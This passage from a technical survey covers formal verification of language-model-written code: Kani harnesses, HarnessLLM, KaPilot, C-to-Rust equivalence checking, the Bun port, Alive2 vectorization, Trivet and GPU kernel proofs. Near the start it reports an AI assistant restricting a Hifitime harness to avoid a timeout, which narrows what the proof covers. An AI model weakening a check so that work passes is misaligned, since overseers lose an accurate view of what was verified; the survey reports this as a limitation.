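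Volunteers and researchers also wrote 694 harnesses with contracts by hand. The campaign has found no new memory-safety vulnerability, though it has led to fixes for documentation errors and missing `unsafe` labels. Cook and colleagues take the lack of new vulnerabilities as a sign that the library's existing tests work well.

### What Kani does not check

The most important gap for unsafe code is Rust's aliasing rules, which limit how pointers to the same value may overlap. This function breaks them:

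```rust
fn twice(x: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    let p = x as *mut i32;
    let (a, b) = unsafe { (&mut *p, &mut *p) };
    *a = 1;
    *b = 2;
    *a
}
```

Both `a` and `b` point to valid memory, so Kani should report no error and conclude that the function returns 2. But Rust allows only one writable reference to a value at a time. A compiler may therefore assume that writing to `b` leaves `a` unchanged, in which case the compiled function may return 1.

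Miri, an interpreter for Rust, can detect this error. It runs a program and reports many kinds of undefined behaviour, including aliasing violations and data races. Like a sanitizer, it checks the program only on the inputs used in that run.

Kani also assumes that the program runs in a single thread, so it cannot find data races or other concurrency errors. It cannot analyse inline assembly, and it needs stubs for calls to code in other languages. It checks generic functions, which work for many types, one concrete type at a time, and Autoharness skipped 9,635 of them in the standard library.

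Loop contracts don't remove every bound. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kani still needs a fixed size limit for arbitrary vectors. Delmas and colleagues say developers have to supply extra contracts for loops over custom iterators. Kani can prove that a loop ends, but not that a recursive function does.

Solver time remains a problem even for short functions. One of the failed Hifitime drafts timed out because it allowed a time scale whose conversion uses the sine function. The AI assistant then restricted the harness to another time scale, which narrowed what the proof covered.

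### HarnessLLM

Autoharness can't generate arguments for many types that a project defines. It can also cause false alarms by generating values that the program never creates, such as a duration with more than a billion nanoseconds in its nanosecond field. *HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a language model to write harnesses from a project's existing tests, which show how its functions are meant to be called.

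The model splits each test into scenarios, one per assertion. It then removes the assertion and turns the constants into parameters, so a test that decodes one text becomes a function that decodes any text. The model creates arbitrary values of complicated types by calling the library's public constructors. Kani compiles the harness, and the model has up to ten attempts to fix any compile errors.

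Wang and colleagues ran this system with GPT-4.1 on nine existing Rust libraries. All 294 harnesses compiled, and an average of about 81% per library did so on the first attempt. Autoharness succeeded on only 41% of the same scenarios. Each harness took an average of 145 seconds and cost $0.03. The paper's "100% success rate" refers to compiling, and the paper does not report how many harnesses passed Kani's checks.

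The harnesses exposed six bugs, all in the pdf-rs library, and its developers have fixed five. One bug was in a function that decodes text two bytes at a time. The existing test used ten bytes, but the harness allowed any length below ten. Kani showed that when the length is odd, the function tries to read a second byte that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues classify all six as memory-safety bugs, but this one causes a panic because Rust checks the index before reading. A damaged PDF can still crash a program this way.

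HarnessLLM has two filters against useless harnesses. One rejects harnesses in which the model defines its own version of a library type, which would let the code compile without testing the real type. The other runs each scenario with the test's original constants and compares the functions it calls with those the test called. About 7% of the scenarios failed this comparison. According to the paper, the system excludes them, but the 294 harnesses seem to include them.

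Neither filter detects a harness whose assumptions exclude every input, or every input that would fail. Because HarnessLLM removes the assertions, its harnesses can find panics and memory errors but not wrong results. For the decoding bug, Wang and colleagues turned off unwinding assertions, so a pass would not have covered executions beyond the unwinding bound.

### KaPilot

KaPilot, also from Ant Group, generates contracts for unsafe functions. It starts from the documentation, because a contract based on faulty code may simply describe the fault. By convention, an unsafe Rust function's documentation has a "Safety" section that lists the conditions callers must meet.

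One model turns this text into a list of requirements, following references to other functions where necessary. Another writes the contract without seeing the function's code. A model then checks that the contract covers every requirement and is neither too strict nor too weak. Kani checks the contract against the code only after this review, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt. Finally, KaPilot takes two contracts that passed and tries to combine the less restrictive precondition with the stronger postcondition.

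KaPilot also tests for vacuous contracts, much as BMC-Agent does with an assertion that always fails. After a contract passes, KaPilot adds the postcondition `false`. If Kani still reports success, no execution reached the end of the function.

This caught an error in a contract for `as_flattened`, which treats a list of arrays as one long list. The documentation sets a size limit for elements that occupy no memory. The model's precondition instead required all elements to occupy no memory. No ordinary list satisfied it, so Kani reported success without checking anything. The model corrected the precondition after KaPilot reported the problem.

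Wang and colleagues tested KaPilot on 54 standard library functions for which experts had written contracts. Two of the researchers graded every contract that passed Kani, counting it as good only if its precondition was no stricter than the experts' and its postcondition was no weaker. A second set of 70 functions from popular libraries had no expert contracts, so nobody graded the results for those.

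| Model | Passed, good | Passed, not good | Failed | Passed in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31 | 17 | 6 | 50 of 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 15 | 11 | 48 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 16 | 4 | 48 of 70 |

With each model, about a third of the contracts that passed Kani were not good. One function returns a pointer with a new address, but its contract required only that the pointer not be null. The share of contracts that are not good may be higher in the second set, whose functions have less documentation.

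The pass rate can therefore be misleading. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 for contracts and returned Kani's errors for up to ten rounds, 28 contracts passed but only 8 were good. The full system did much better, with 31 good contracts out of 48, but someone still has to identify the 17 that aren't good. The vacuity test can't identify them, because it detects only contracts that exclude every execution. The paper reports no bugs found with KaPilot's contracts.

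### Rust that models wrote

There is much less evidence about model-written Rust. The clearest case is Claude's C Compiler, in which BMC-Agent used Kani to find seven defects. So few defects, all from one project, are weak evidence of how often model-written Rust fails.

*LLM4C2Rust* (2026) uses simpler measures to evaluate Rust programs that models translated from C, namely compiler errors and the number of unsafe lines. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo reduced the unsafe lines in a translation of the Unix program `cat` from 35 to 1. This leaves less code for a reviewer or Kani to examine, but it does not show that the remaining unsafe line is sound or that the program works.

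HarnessLLM and KaPilot would probably need little change to run on model-written Rust, but their results might be less reliable. HarnessLLM takes its scenarios from tests, and KaPilot takes its requirements from documentation. If the same model wrote the code, the tests and the documentation, one misunderstanding could appear in all three. Kani could then verify the code against a contract that contains the same mistake.

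## Checking Rust translations against the C original

When a model translates C to Rust, a checker can use the C program as the specification, because it already runs and people rely on it. Most generated code lacks such an independent description of what it should do. The model usually did not write the C, so if it gets the task wrong, the two programs should behave differently. Interest in such translations is high because safe Rust rules out most memory errors. In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme called TRACTOR to automate them.

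### The equivalence query

The check gives both programs the same arbitrary inputs and asserts that their outputs match. Suppose a function takes a number, writes a result through a pointer and returns a status code. A Kani harness could look like this:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn same_behaviour() {
    let x: i32 = kani::any();
    let before: i32 = kani::any();
    let (mut a, mut b) = (before, before);
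    assert!(old(x, &mut a) == new(x, &mut b));
    assert!(a == b);
}
```

Both `a` and `b` start with the same arbitrary value, so the check also catches a new version that forgets to write its result.

The comparison has to cover everything a caller can observe, including the return value, any memory the function changes through its pointers, and errors. A C function often returns −1 or a null pointer on failure, whereas a Rust function may return `None` or panic, so someone has to decide which of these correspond.

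Kani can't analyse C, so the old program first has to be available in a form that Kani can read.

### VERT

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, solved this by translating each program twice:

1. A compiler turns the source into WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run, and an existing tool called rWasm turns that into Rust. The result is almost unreadable, but it behaves like the original if both tools are correct.
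2. A language model writes a readable Rust version. VERT fixes compile errors using the compiler's suggestions, or asks the model to try again.
3. VERT runs both versions on random inputs for up to 120 seconds. This is called property-based testing.
4. Kani compares them on arbitrary inputs up to an unwinding bound, with unwinding assertions off, again for up to 120 seconds.
5. VERT then turns the unwinding assertions on and raises the bound until Kani covers every iteration or runs out of time.

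If a check finds a difference, VERT adds the failing inputs to the prompt and the model tries again, up to 20 times in total.

Since the WebAssembly version looks like assembly code, VERT also has to find where the inputs go in it. It starts from a sample call, such as one that reverses the digits of 123, with an expected result of 321. It changes both numbers, translates the program again and looks for the constants that changed. The harness then replaces those constants with arbitrary values.

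Most of the test programs were C++, C and Go solutions to programming-contest problems. The best of the four models was Anthropic's Claude 2, which is now very old.

| Source language | Programs | Compiled | Passed random tests | Passed bounded check | Passed full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 569 | 539 | 295 | 233 | 19 |
| C | 520 | 339 | 209 | 193 | 15 |
| Go | 341 | 317 | 195 | 159 | 9 |

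Overall, 49% of the programs passed the random tests, 41% the bounded check and 3% the full check. The paper's abstract gives 54% and 42% for the first two. Even the full check limits arrays to the size in the sample call, so it would miss a difference that appears only with longer arrays.

When Claude 2 retried without counterexamples in VERT, 644 programs passed the random tests and 109 passed the bounded check. With counterexamples, 699 passed the random tests and 585 passed the bounded check. This suggests that many of the errors the random tests missed involved inputs that such tests rarely cover.

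Loops were the main obstacle for Kani. Of the programs it failed to verify, 86% contained an explicit loop over their input. Pointers were difficult for the language model. When Yang and colleagues also tried 14 pointer-heavy fragments of real C projects, seven of the translations passed random testing, all from fragments of at most 32 lines, and only two passed the bounded check.

The researchers tried to prove five fragments on which Kani timed out by writing proofs by hand in Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust. They succeeded on three. One of the three, a 15-line function that reads a number from text, needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

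### RustAssure

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compares functions one at a time using symbolic execution, which runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and follows each path separately. For a function that returns `x + 1` if `x` is positive and 0 otherwise, symbolic execution records both results and the condition for each. Bai and Palit compile the C and the Rust to LLVM's intermediate code, run both through KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, and compare the resulting expressions.

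Two programs rarely place the same object at the same address, so comparing pointers directly would be useless. RustAssure compares the data they point to instead, which means matching the ways the two languages lay out data:

- Rust may reorder the fields of a struct, so RustAssure adds an attribute that makes the compiler keep them in C's order.
- A C pointer that may be null often becomes an `Option` in Rust. RustAssure treats the `Option` as the pointer inside it.
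- Rust strings, slices and vectors store a pointer to their data together with a length. RustAssure follows that pointer and compares the contents with the C array.

RustAssure treats calls to external functions as returning arbitrary values, so it can check a function even if the functions it calls have not compiled. It can find an error in a called function only by checking that called function itself.

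The tests used five C projects totaling 4,500 lines and 176 functions. GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 158 functions (89.8%). According to the paper's abstract, 72% of these had equivalent symbolic return values. In the paper's table, however, 72% is the share of output values (237 of 328), not functions, and one function can have several outputs.

Some of the mismatches were real errors. For example, when one C function that decodes a character is given invalid text, it returns −1 and stores the first byte of the input through a pointer. GPT-4o's version also returns −1 but stores a partly decoded value. The library's tests check only the return value in this case, so they miss the difference.

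A mismatch can also be a false alarm. RustAssure represents each expression as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, rather than using a solver to check whether the expressions always have the same value. It can therefore report a mismatch between equal expressions, such as `x * 2` and `x + x`, because their graphs differ. A memory error in the C code can also cause a mismatch when the Rust is correct. In the two projects that Bai and Palit reviewed by hand, 51 of the 59 mismatches they classified were real errors, and they found no errors that RustAssure had missed.

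A match is strong evidence but not a proof, because KLEE reached only 72% to 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the project and model, and RustAssure fixed slice length at 100.

### Proofs without a bound

Many recent tools still rely on tests. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines two programs as equivalent if they print the same output on a test suite. By that standard, the system solved 81% of 104 programming problems.

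*Heimdall* (2026) translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, and accepts a translation only after formally checking that it is symbolically equivalent to the original. VERT can't handle these programs because eBPF has its own instruction format and can't go through WebAssembly.

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) describe the other project, R2C2, in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. AI agents write a proof that the Rust code has only behaviours the C code allowed. The proof assistant Rocq then checks each proof, so an agent's mistake can't lead R2C2 to accept an invalid proof.

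In one example, a C function copies an array, sorts the copy and loops over it to look for duplicates. The Rust version uses a vector and a chain of library calls. R2C2 treats both the array and the vector as a list, and describes both sorting functions as putting the list in order. The proof can then track the list through both programs, even though their memory layouts and loops differ.

R2C2 proved translations correct for 486 of 519 C programs from VERT's collection, with no limit on loop iterations. It also found three incorrect translations, with counterexamples that neither VERT nor RustAssure found, and left the other 30 programs undecided. VERT's full check passed only 15 of 520 C programs, but it had only two minutes per check and used a much weaker model. R2C2 took an average of 23 minutes and cost an average of $2.91 per program.

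The proofs assume that R2C2's descriptions of the Rust library functions are accurate. The method also covers only programs with a single public function, and most of the programs tested were small. The reported test closest to real software is a case study on QOI, a small image compression library.

### One overflow, three translations

Suppose the C original computes the average of two numbers:

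```c
int average(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, the sum overflows. This is undefined behaviour, but on common machines the function returns −147,483,648. The table shows whether each of three possible Rust versions would pass two comparisons.

| Rust version | Result for these inputs | Matches VERT's WebAssembly version | Allowed by the C standard |
|---|---|---|---|
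| `(a + b) / 2` | Panics in a debug build, −147,483,648 in a release build | No, because Kani reports the overflow | Yes |
| `a.wrapping_add(b) / 2` | −147,483,648 | Yes | Yes |
| `((a as i64 + b as i64) / 2) as i32` | 2,000,000,000 | No | Yes |

Addition in WebAssembly wraps around on overflow, so compiling the C to WebAssembly defines a result that the C standard leaves undefined for signed integers. VERT would therefore accept only the Rust version that always reproduces the wrong average, and would reject the only one that computes the right average.

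R2C2 is more permissive. In LLVM's intermediate code, the C overflow produces a special value called poison, and R2C2 lets the Rust code return any number in its place, which permits the second and third versions. A panic returns no number, so the first version might fail the check in a debug build even though the C standard would allow it.

RustAssure could give yet another result, because it removes number conversions that the Rust compiler adds for overflow checks before it compares expressions. If it also removed the conversions to `i64`, all three versions would look the same as the C original.

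### When the original has bugs

Allowing any result after undefined behaviour can make a proof almost worthless. For example, `make_ramp` has undefined behaviour for every `n` from 0 upwards, so a Rust function that returned an empty vector for all of these inputs would count as a correct translation. It is therefore worth running a tool such as ESBMC first, to find the inputs for which the C code can serve as a specification.

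Bugs without undefined behaviour cause the opposite problem. The subtraction in Hifitime that should have been an addition was well defined, so a translation that copied it would pass every check described here, and one that corrected it would fail.

Whether to keep such a bug depends on who uses the program. Other software may rely on the wrong result, particularly if the program is a public library. The safest approach is probably to reproduce the old behaviour first, prove the translation equivalent, and then fix each bug as a separate change that people can review. A team that fixes bugs during the translation has to list the affected inputs and exclude them from the comparison. R2C2 lets users specify which inputs are valid, which could be used to exclude them.

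### Porting Bun

The largest translation with a detailed public account used no formal equivalence check, as far as that account shows. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language with manual memory management like C's. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports moving it to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, at a cost of about $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is not independent.

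The main evidence of correctness was Bun's test suite, which makes about 1.4 million assertions on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions and, as Willison (2026) points out, serve as a conformance test for the port. The tests passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the code, and he reports that none were skipped or deleted.

At least two other Claude instances also reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read much of the code himself, side by side with the Zig. After the merge, the team fuzzed Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes, and began running Miri on a growing part of the code.

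Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Equivalence checking would have suited some of them better than others:

- A Zig helper that read text two bytes at a time ignored an odd byte at the end. Its Rust replacement panicked. Kani found a very similar error in pdf-rs, and a comparison of the two helpers would probably have exposed this one within a few iterations.
- The port placed a call that updates a list of files inside `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from release builds along with everything in it. Debug builds worked, so a checker would have found the error only by analysing the release build.
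- The Zig code contained an off-by-one error in a list of file names. A placeholder in the port cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit. Rust then panicked where the Zig release builds for macOS and Linux would have written past the end. Finding this by unrolling loops would probably have taken hundreds of thousands of iterations.

The team also did not want strict equivalence. The first Rust release fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. One test failed because of an improvement in the port. It required an error for a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust parser used less memory per level and read the file successfully.

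Formally checking all of Bun would be far beyond any of these tools. Bun has more than 100 times as much code as RustAssure's five projects combined, and it calls large C and C++ libraries, including a JavaScript engine. About 4% of the new Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, mostly because of those libraries. Checking selected functions seems much more feasible, starting with small ones that convert data and call no outside code, such as the two-byte text helper.

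## Proving model-optimized code equivalent with LLM-Vectorizer and Alive2

When a model rewrites a function to make it faster, the original can again serve as the specification. Comparing the two versions is easier than comparing C with Rust because one compiler can translate both into the same intermediate code. Researchers developed this kind of check, called translation validation, in the 1990s to verify the output of optimizing compilers. It checks each rewrite separately, so nobody has to trust the compiler or model that produced it.

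Alive2 is the leading translation validator for LLVM. It takes the old and new versions of a function in LLVM's intermediate code and unrolls any loops up to a bound. It then uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one did not allow. If no such input exists, the new version refines the old one, at least within the bound.

### Refinement and its direction

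LLVM has two kinds of undefined behaviour. Some operations, such as division by zero, are undefined immediately. Others, such as signed overflow, produce poison, which spreads to any result computed from it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement with three rules that must hold for every input:

- If the old version has immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything.
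- If the old version returns poison, the new one may return any value, or poison, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the old version returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value and must not have immediate undefined behaviour.

A model can validly replace `x * 2 / 2` with `x`, where `x` is a 32-bit signed integer. If the multiplication overflows, the old version returns poison, so the new one may return `x`. If it doesn't overflow, both versions return `x`.

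Replacing `x * 2 / 2` with `x` is invalid for unsigned integers, which wrap around. If `x` is a 32-bit integer equal to 2³¹, doubling it wraps to 0, so the original code returns 0. The new version returns 2³¹, so the solver can report this input as a counterexample.

Refinement also works in only one direction. Replacing a signed `x` with `x * 2 / 2` is invalid because, when `x` is 2³⁰, the original returns an ordinary value and the replacement returns poison.

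### Rewriting loops with vector instructions

Most modern processors have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Intel's AVX2 instructions, for example, can add eight pairs of 32-bit integers in one step. Compilers try to use such instructions automatically, but they leave a loop unchanged if they can't show that the result will stay the same.

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, had GPT-4 rewrite these loops. GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler all failed to vectorize this one, shown here with different variable names:

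```c
for (int k = 0; k < n - 1; k++) {
    p[k] = p[k] * q[k];
    r[k] = r[k] + p[k + 1] * s[k];
}
```

Each iteration reads `p[k + 1]`, which the next iteration overwrites. GPT-4's version loads eight elements starting at `p[k]` and another eight starting at `p[k + 1]` before it writes anything, so, like the original, it reads each value before overwriting it. It ran 2.1 times as fast as the original compiled with Intel's compiler, 7.4 times as fast as the Clang build and 8.1 times as fast as the GCC build.

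LLM-Vectorizer tests each candidate by running it and the original code on random arrays and comparing the results. If the results differ, it can return the arrays to the model for another attempt. For example, one loop multiplies the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. GPT-4's first version multiplied each of the first eight elements by 2. Given the test results, GPT-4 produced a version that started with the factors 2, 4, …, 16 and added 16 to each for every further block of eight.

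### Making the queries tractable

Candidates that pass the tests go to Alive2. One iteration of the vector loop typically does the work of eight iterations of the original, so Taneja and colleagues compare a single vector iteration with the matching iterations of the original. They assume that the total number of iterations is a multiple of eight. For nested loops, they require the outer loops to be identical and check only the inner ones.

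They also assume that the arrays don't overlap. For example, a loop might set `a[i] = b[i] + 1`. If `b` starts one element before `a` in memory, then `b[i]` is the same element as `a[i - 1]`, and each iteration of the original uses the result of the one before. The vector version reads eight old values at once, so it gives a different answer. Without the assumption, Alive2 would reject even this simple rewrite.

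Many queries still ran out of time or memory, so two further steps simplify them:

- C-level unrolling replaces the original loop with eight copies of its body before compilation. Because of the multiple-of-eight assumption, the copies don't need to test whether the loop should stop, which leaves fewer paths for the solver to consider.
- Splitting checks each array element in a separate query. It works only if iteration `i` uses no array elements other than those at index `i`, and if no other variable carries a value from one iteration to the next.

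### Results on 149 loops

The benchmark was TSVC, a collection of 149 loops for testing how well compilers vectorize. GPT-4 produced a version that passed the tests for 72 loops with one attempt per loop, and for 125 with up to 100 attempts. The table shows the results for those 125, with each method applied to the cases the previous one left undecided.

| Method | Checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
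|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2's own unrolling | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| C-level unrolling | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Splitting | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 125 | 57 | 37 | 31 |

The two simplifications more than doubled the number of proofs. The paper reports 61 refuted loops, but 24 of those had already failed the tests.

Alive2 refuted 30% of the loops whose rewrites had passed the tests, although some of these errors may rarely matter. One such loop, slightly simplified, is:

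```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (b[i] > 0) a[i] = b[i] + d[i] * e[i];
    else          a[i] = c[i] + d[i] * e[i];
}
```

GPT-4's version computes both results for eight elements and then selects the right one for each, so it reads `c` even where the original does not. If every element of `b` is positive, a caller could safely pass the original a null pointer for `c`, but the new version would try to read from it. Tests with full-length arrays don't reveal this difference. A developer whose arrays always have the same length might reasonably accept the rewrite. The paper does not report how many of the 37 refutations are this mild.

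The 57 proofs also have gaps. Alive2 proved the corrected version of the loop that multiplies by 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the printed code processes only complete blocks of eight. If `n` is 10, it leaves the last two elements unchanged, and the proof doesn't cover this case because 10 is not a multiple of eight. A check of one vector iteration would also miss an error that appears only after the first block, as it would if GPT-4 had forgotten to add 16 after each block. A test on a longer array would probably catch that error, so the tests are still useful after a proof.

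Taneja and colleagues report that the verified code ran 1.1 to 9.4 times as fast as the compilers' output. That range excludes some loops that became slower, mostly simple ones that compilers already vectorize well. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably produce more correct candidates.

### VecTrans checks before vectorization

In *VecTrans* (2025), Zheng, Wu and colleagues have the model rewrite a loop as ordinary C that the compiler can vectorize itself. One benchmark loop reads the middle element of an array in every iteration and changes that element once, halfway through. The model splits the loop at that point, so neither half depends on a value that changes while it runs.

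Alive2 compares the old and new code before the compiler adds vector instructions. The two versions are more alike at that stage, which makes the query easier, and the same C code works on different processors. But the check doesn't cover the compiler's vectorization, so users have to trust the compiler for that step.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-V3 on 51 functions that compilers had failed to vectorize, all but one of them from a newer version of TSVC. It vectorized 24, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.77 times, and cost about $0.012 per function. The share of functions vectorized fell from 46% to 33% without Alive2, to 25% without unit tests and to 21% without the compiler's messages. The unit tests helped more than Alive2 because they also worked on code too complicated for it.

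One wrong rewrite passed both checks. Simplified, the original was:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (d[i] < 0) return;
    a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
}
```

The model moved the test into a loop of its own:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (d[i] < 0) return;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
```

If `d` contains 1 and then −1, the original updates `a[0]` before it stops, but the new version updates nothing. The unit tests missed this because the model had written them with mostly positive numbers. Zheng and colleagues attribute Alive2's wrong result to its bound on loop iterations. The bound was presumably very low, since two iterations should be enough to expose the difference.

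### Trivet and proofs without bounds

Alive2 also works with fixed integer sizes. It can prove the rewrite of `x * 2 / 2` correct for 32-bit integers, but it needs a separate proof for 64-bit integers. Liao and colleagues built Trivet to remove both limits by having a language model, GPT-5.5, write proofs in Lean.

An ordinary program states the refinement theorem in Lean and splits it into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur. It proves the routine cases, such as those where the old version has immediate undefined behaviour and the new version may therefore do anything. The model tries to prove the remaining cases, mainly by showing that both versions return the same value, and searches for a counterexample in parallel. Lean checks the proof or counterexample, as Rocq does for R2C2.

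For a loop, the model also supplies an invariant. In one example, the old code divides `n` by `a`, then counts how many times it can subtract `b` from the result. The new code computes `n / (a * b)` directly. The invariant is that the number of subtractions made so far plus the number remaining always equals `n / (a * b)`. Lean can then prove the two versions equivalent by induction for any number of iterations.

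The tests used 148 rewrites based on the LLVM project's records, half of them valid. The rewrites are compiler optimizations, not changes a model made to particular programs. Each tool had two hours per case.

| Rewrites | Cases | Trivet decided | Alive2 decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed size | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Valid, any size | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Invalid, fixed size | 30 | 30 | 29 |
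| Invalid, any size | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Not run |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Not run |

The fixed-size comparison favours Trivet, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the cases because Alive2 couldn't finish them in ten seconds. On the 15 easier valid cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. So it makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the cases Alive2 can't settle. Trivet typically costs about $1.50 per proof for code without loops.

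In the case that Trivet failed to decide, `x * n` replaces a loop that adds `x` to a total `n` times. The replacement is incorrect when `n` is 0 and `x` is poison, because the old code returns 0 without using `x`, while the new code returns poison. Overflow doesn't cause a problem because both versions wrap around.

Trivet supports only integer operations and one simple form of loop. It doesn't support memory access, so it couldn't check any of LLM-Vectorizer's loops, which all work on arrays.

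### GPU kernels and the order of additions

All the TSVC loops that Taneja and colleagues used work on integers. Integers add up to the same sum in any order if overflow wraps around, but floating-point sums can depend on the order. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, because the next representable number is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

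This matters most for GPU kernels, functions that run in thousands of parallel threads on a graphics processor. Language models now write many of them to speed up machine learning. A fast kernel divides a long sum among its threads, which changes the order of the additions and usually the last few digits of the result. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, so an exact check would reject nearly all of them.

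Tests avoid this by accepting small differences, but a bug can also cause a small difference. For example, a kernel that omits a step limiting extreme values may pass on typical inputs. Another option is to prove a bound on the rounding error, but Driscoll and colleagues say such bounds are of little use here because contrived inputs can make the worst-case error from reordering enormous.

Their checker, Volta, instead treats the numbers as exact real numbers, for which order makes no difference. It runs each kernel on symbols, one thread at a time, and derives a formula for every output. It also records which threads read and write each location in shared memory, so it can report data races. Finally, it checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

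Volta proved a model-written convolution kernel equivalent to a simple reference in about 46 seconds. The kernel, which the model had optimized over 13 rounds, ran at 1.8 times the speed of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. Volta also verified three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code, each in under a minute. Volta requires fixed array sizes and doesn't support branches that depend on the data. It compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way.

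Exact arithmetic can hide serious errors too. The softmax function, which language models use heavily, has two common forms:

eˣⁱ / Σ eˣʲ and eˣⁱ⁻ᴹ / Σ eˣʲ⁻ᴹ

Here xᵢ is one of the inputs, the sum runs over all inputs xⱼ, and M is the largest input. With real numbers the two forms are equal, because the factor e⁻ᴹ cancels. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes infinity. If xᵢ is 100, the left form divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", while the right form works. Volta would accept a rewrite in either direction, including the one that introduces this failure.

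### Lean proofs for kernels

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also uses exact arithmetic, but has language models write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch definition. Ordinary code translates the kernel into Lean, so the model can't change what it has to prove. With GLM 5.3, the system verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five kernels that combine several operations, using an average of 107 million input tokens per kernel.

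To test LARK, Zhang and colleagues introduced one error into each of 42 copies of verified kernels, and LARK rejected them all. It also verified nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source projects, after the researchers made small changes to them, such as narrowing a 64-bit index to 32 bits. The proofs apply to the changed versions.

LARK rejected the tenth kernel because one thread reads a value while another may be writing it. The kernel never uses that value, so the race is harmless and no test of the output could reveal it. However, LARK models memory as unbounded, so unlike Volta it cannot detect an out-of-bounds write.

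Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, keep 32-bit floating-point numbers in their proofs. They treat functions such as eˣ as unknown and assume only that PyTorch and the kernel compute them the same way. Their system therefore can't prove that eˣ / (1 + eˣ) equals 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and it shouldn't, because for x = 100 the first expression gives "not a number" and the second gives 1.

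The same strictness rules out proving that a reordered sum equals the original, since the results can differ. This excludes many optimizations that make kernels fast, and Browne and colleagues say they are not trying to produce fast kernels. Their method seems best suited to kernels that process each element separately.

For kernels that reorder additions, the practical choice is to combine a proof over real numbers with numerical tests. LARK's reports include the result and tolerance of a GPU test next to the theorem. The proof covers data races and errors in the formula, while the test covers rounding and overflow, but only on the inputs it tries. For softmax, those inputs should include some above 88, where eˣ starts to overflow in 32-bit floating point.

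## Deductive verification of model-written C with VeCoGen and related tools

New code has no older version to check equivalence against, so someone has to specify what it should do. A deductive verifier can then prove that the code meets that specification for every input. Most work that combines deductive verification with language models and C uses Frama-C, the platform that also includes Eva. Developers write Frama-C specifications, called contracts, in the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language (ACSL), inside comments that the compiler ignores.

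### From a contract to proof obligations

This function returns the absolute value of a number:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result >= 0; */
int absolute(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The `ensures` clause is the postcondition, where `\result` is the return value. The `assigns` clause lists the memory the function may change. A `requires` clause would add a precondition, but this contract has none yet.

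Frama-C's WP plugin takes its name from the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the inputs that guarantees the postcondition. WP finds it by working backwards through the code. At `return -x`, it replaces `\result` in the postcondition with `-x`. At an assignment such as `y = x + 1`, it would replace `y` with `x + 1`. At an `if`, it combines what the two branches need, each under its own condition. With an arrow for "implies", the result here is:

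(x < 0 → −x ≥ 0) ∧ (x ≥ 0 → x ≥ 0)

WP then has to show that the contract's precondition implies this formula. It splits the task into proof obligations, which Frama-C calls goals, and passes them to automatic provers such as Alt-Ergo and Z3. Both halves of the formula are true for every integer, so the proof succeeds without a precondition.

However, the function can still fail. WP normally treats signed arithmetic as exact and leaves overflow to the RTE plugin, whose name stands for run-time errors. RTE adds a check before the negation that its result fits in an `int`:

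x < 0 → −x ≤ 2,147,483,647

This is false for exactly one value, the smallest `int`, −2,147,483,648, which has no positive counterpart. The provers therefore can't prove the goal. Adding a precondition repairs the contract:

```c
requires x > -2147483648;
```

WP can now assume this condition, which makes the overflow goal provable. However, wherever verified code calls `absolute`, WP has to prove that the argument is above the smallest `int`.

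A caller also can't assume anything about the result beyond what the contract states. This contract requires only that the result be at least zero, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it too. Adding `ensures \result == x || \result == -x` rules that function out.

### What a loop adds

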